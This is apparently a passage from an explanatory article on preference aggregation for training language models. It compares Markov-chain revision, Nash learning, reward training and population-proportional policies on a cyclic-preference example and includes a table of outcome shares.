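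This example uses the uneven cycle, with U as the log-odds and the same reference model. From A, the next response is A, B or C with probabilities 38%, 16% and 46%. From B, the probabilities are 64%, 27% and 9%, and from C they are 17%, 62% and 21%. The long-run shares are 40% for A, 32% for B and 27% for C. If U is instead the preference probability minus one half, the shares are closer to even, at 35%, 34% and 31%.

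These shares differ from the Nash policy's 50%, 10% and 40% mainly because the chain includes a pull towards the reference model. Adding an equally strong pull to Nash learning, with the same log-odds, gives 42%, 32% and 26%. Even a scalar reward equal to each response's average log-odds gives 40%, 35% and 24%. Koriyama and Liang prove that when the cyclic part of the preferences is small, the chain and Nash learning make the same first correction to this scalar solution, and two rounds produce most of that correction. The choice of method therefore matters most when developers weaken the pull towards the reference model.

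The computation is simpler than for Nash learning because developers need to train only one reviser and can reuse it. But each answer takes several generations, and the reviser relies on the same preference model. With a much stronger preference for winning responses, the chain follows the cycle almost exactly. In the even cycle, a user then sees their favourite after two answers on average, compared with three for independent draws.

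### Answers in proportion to the population

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, object to following majority preference itself. If 50.1% of people prefer one response and 49.9% another, both unpenalised reward training and Nash learning produce a model that always gives the first. A tiny change in opinion or an error in measuring it can reverse the result. Kim, Zhang and colleagues would rather the model give each response about as often as people rank it first.

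Pairwise comparisons set only an upper limit on the share of people who rank a response first. Everyone who ranks A first also prefers A to its strongest rival, so this share cannot exceed A's lowest win rate. Kim and colleagues make each response's probability proportional to this limit. In the even cycle, every limit is one third. In the uneven cycle, the limits are 45%, 30% and 25%, which already add up to 100% and equal the shares of annotators who rank each response first.

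The probabilities do not always match the share of people who rank each response first. Suppose half of a group ranks three responses A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair is tied, so each response gets a probability of one third, although nobody ranks B first. A group split between B, A, C and C, A, B would produce the same comparisons, so no method that uses only comparisons could distinguish the two groups.

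Answering proportionally also means giving some answers that most people dislike. Kim and colleagues prove that no method can both guarantee every group some share of the answers in this way and always choose a response that beats all others. They therefore add a setting that gradually shifts the policy towards the response whose worst defeat is mildest, which is the Stackelberg Leader's choice. In a test with 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, the proportional policy won 60% of comparisons with a policy that chose films at random, while reward training won 78% and Nash learning 77%. But reward training and Nash learning gave at least one group's favourite film no chance of appearing, and groups could gain more under them by misreporting their preferences.

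### Whether majorities are the right target

The methods can be compared on the uneven cycle by how often a random annotator receives their first choice, and by how many people would prefer the best single alternative to the policy's answer:

| Policy | A | B | C | Receives first choice | Prefers the best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100% | 0% | 0% | 45% | 55% |
| Nash | 50% | 10% | 40% | 36% | 50% |
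| Markov chain, using log-odds | 40% | 32% | 27% | 35% | 55% |
| Population-proportional | 45% | 30% | 25% | 36% | 55% |

Scalar reward training with even sampling and no regularization towards the reference model would also always choose A, as the Leader does. Always choosing A satisfies more people than any of the random policies, but the same 55% never receive their first choice. Nash learning reduces the worst defeat by only five points and gives fewer people their favourite. The proportional policy gives each group its favourite in proportion to the group's size. Which is fairest depends on whether developers care most about the typical user, the worst defeat or the representation of each group.

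These figures are all averages, which can hide serious failures. Horwitz, Gonzales and colleagues (2026), in *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty*, point out that Nash learning treats two policies alike if they have the same average win rate, even if one occasionally gives a catastrophic answer. Their alternative gives extra weight to bad outcomes, and they report better safety results without a statistically significant fall in the average win rate.

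Giving more weight to rare defeats does not show how much each defeat matters, so every method here still has the problem of the college-admissions chatbot. Developers who want to protect people from large harms need some information about the size of those harms, whether or not the preferences contain a cycle.
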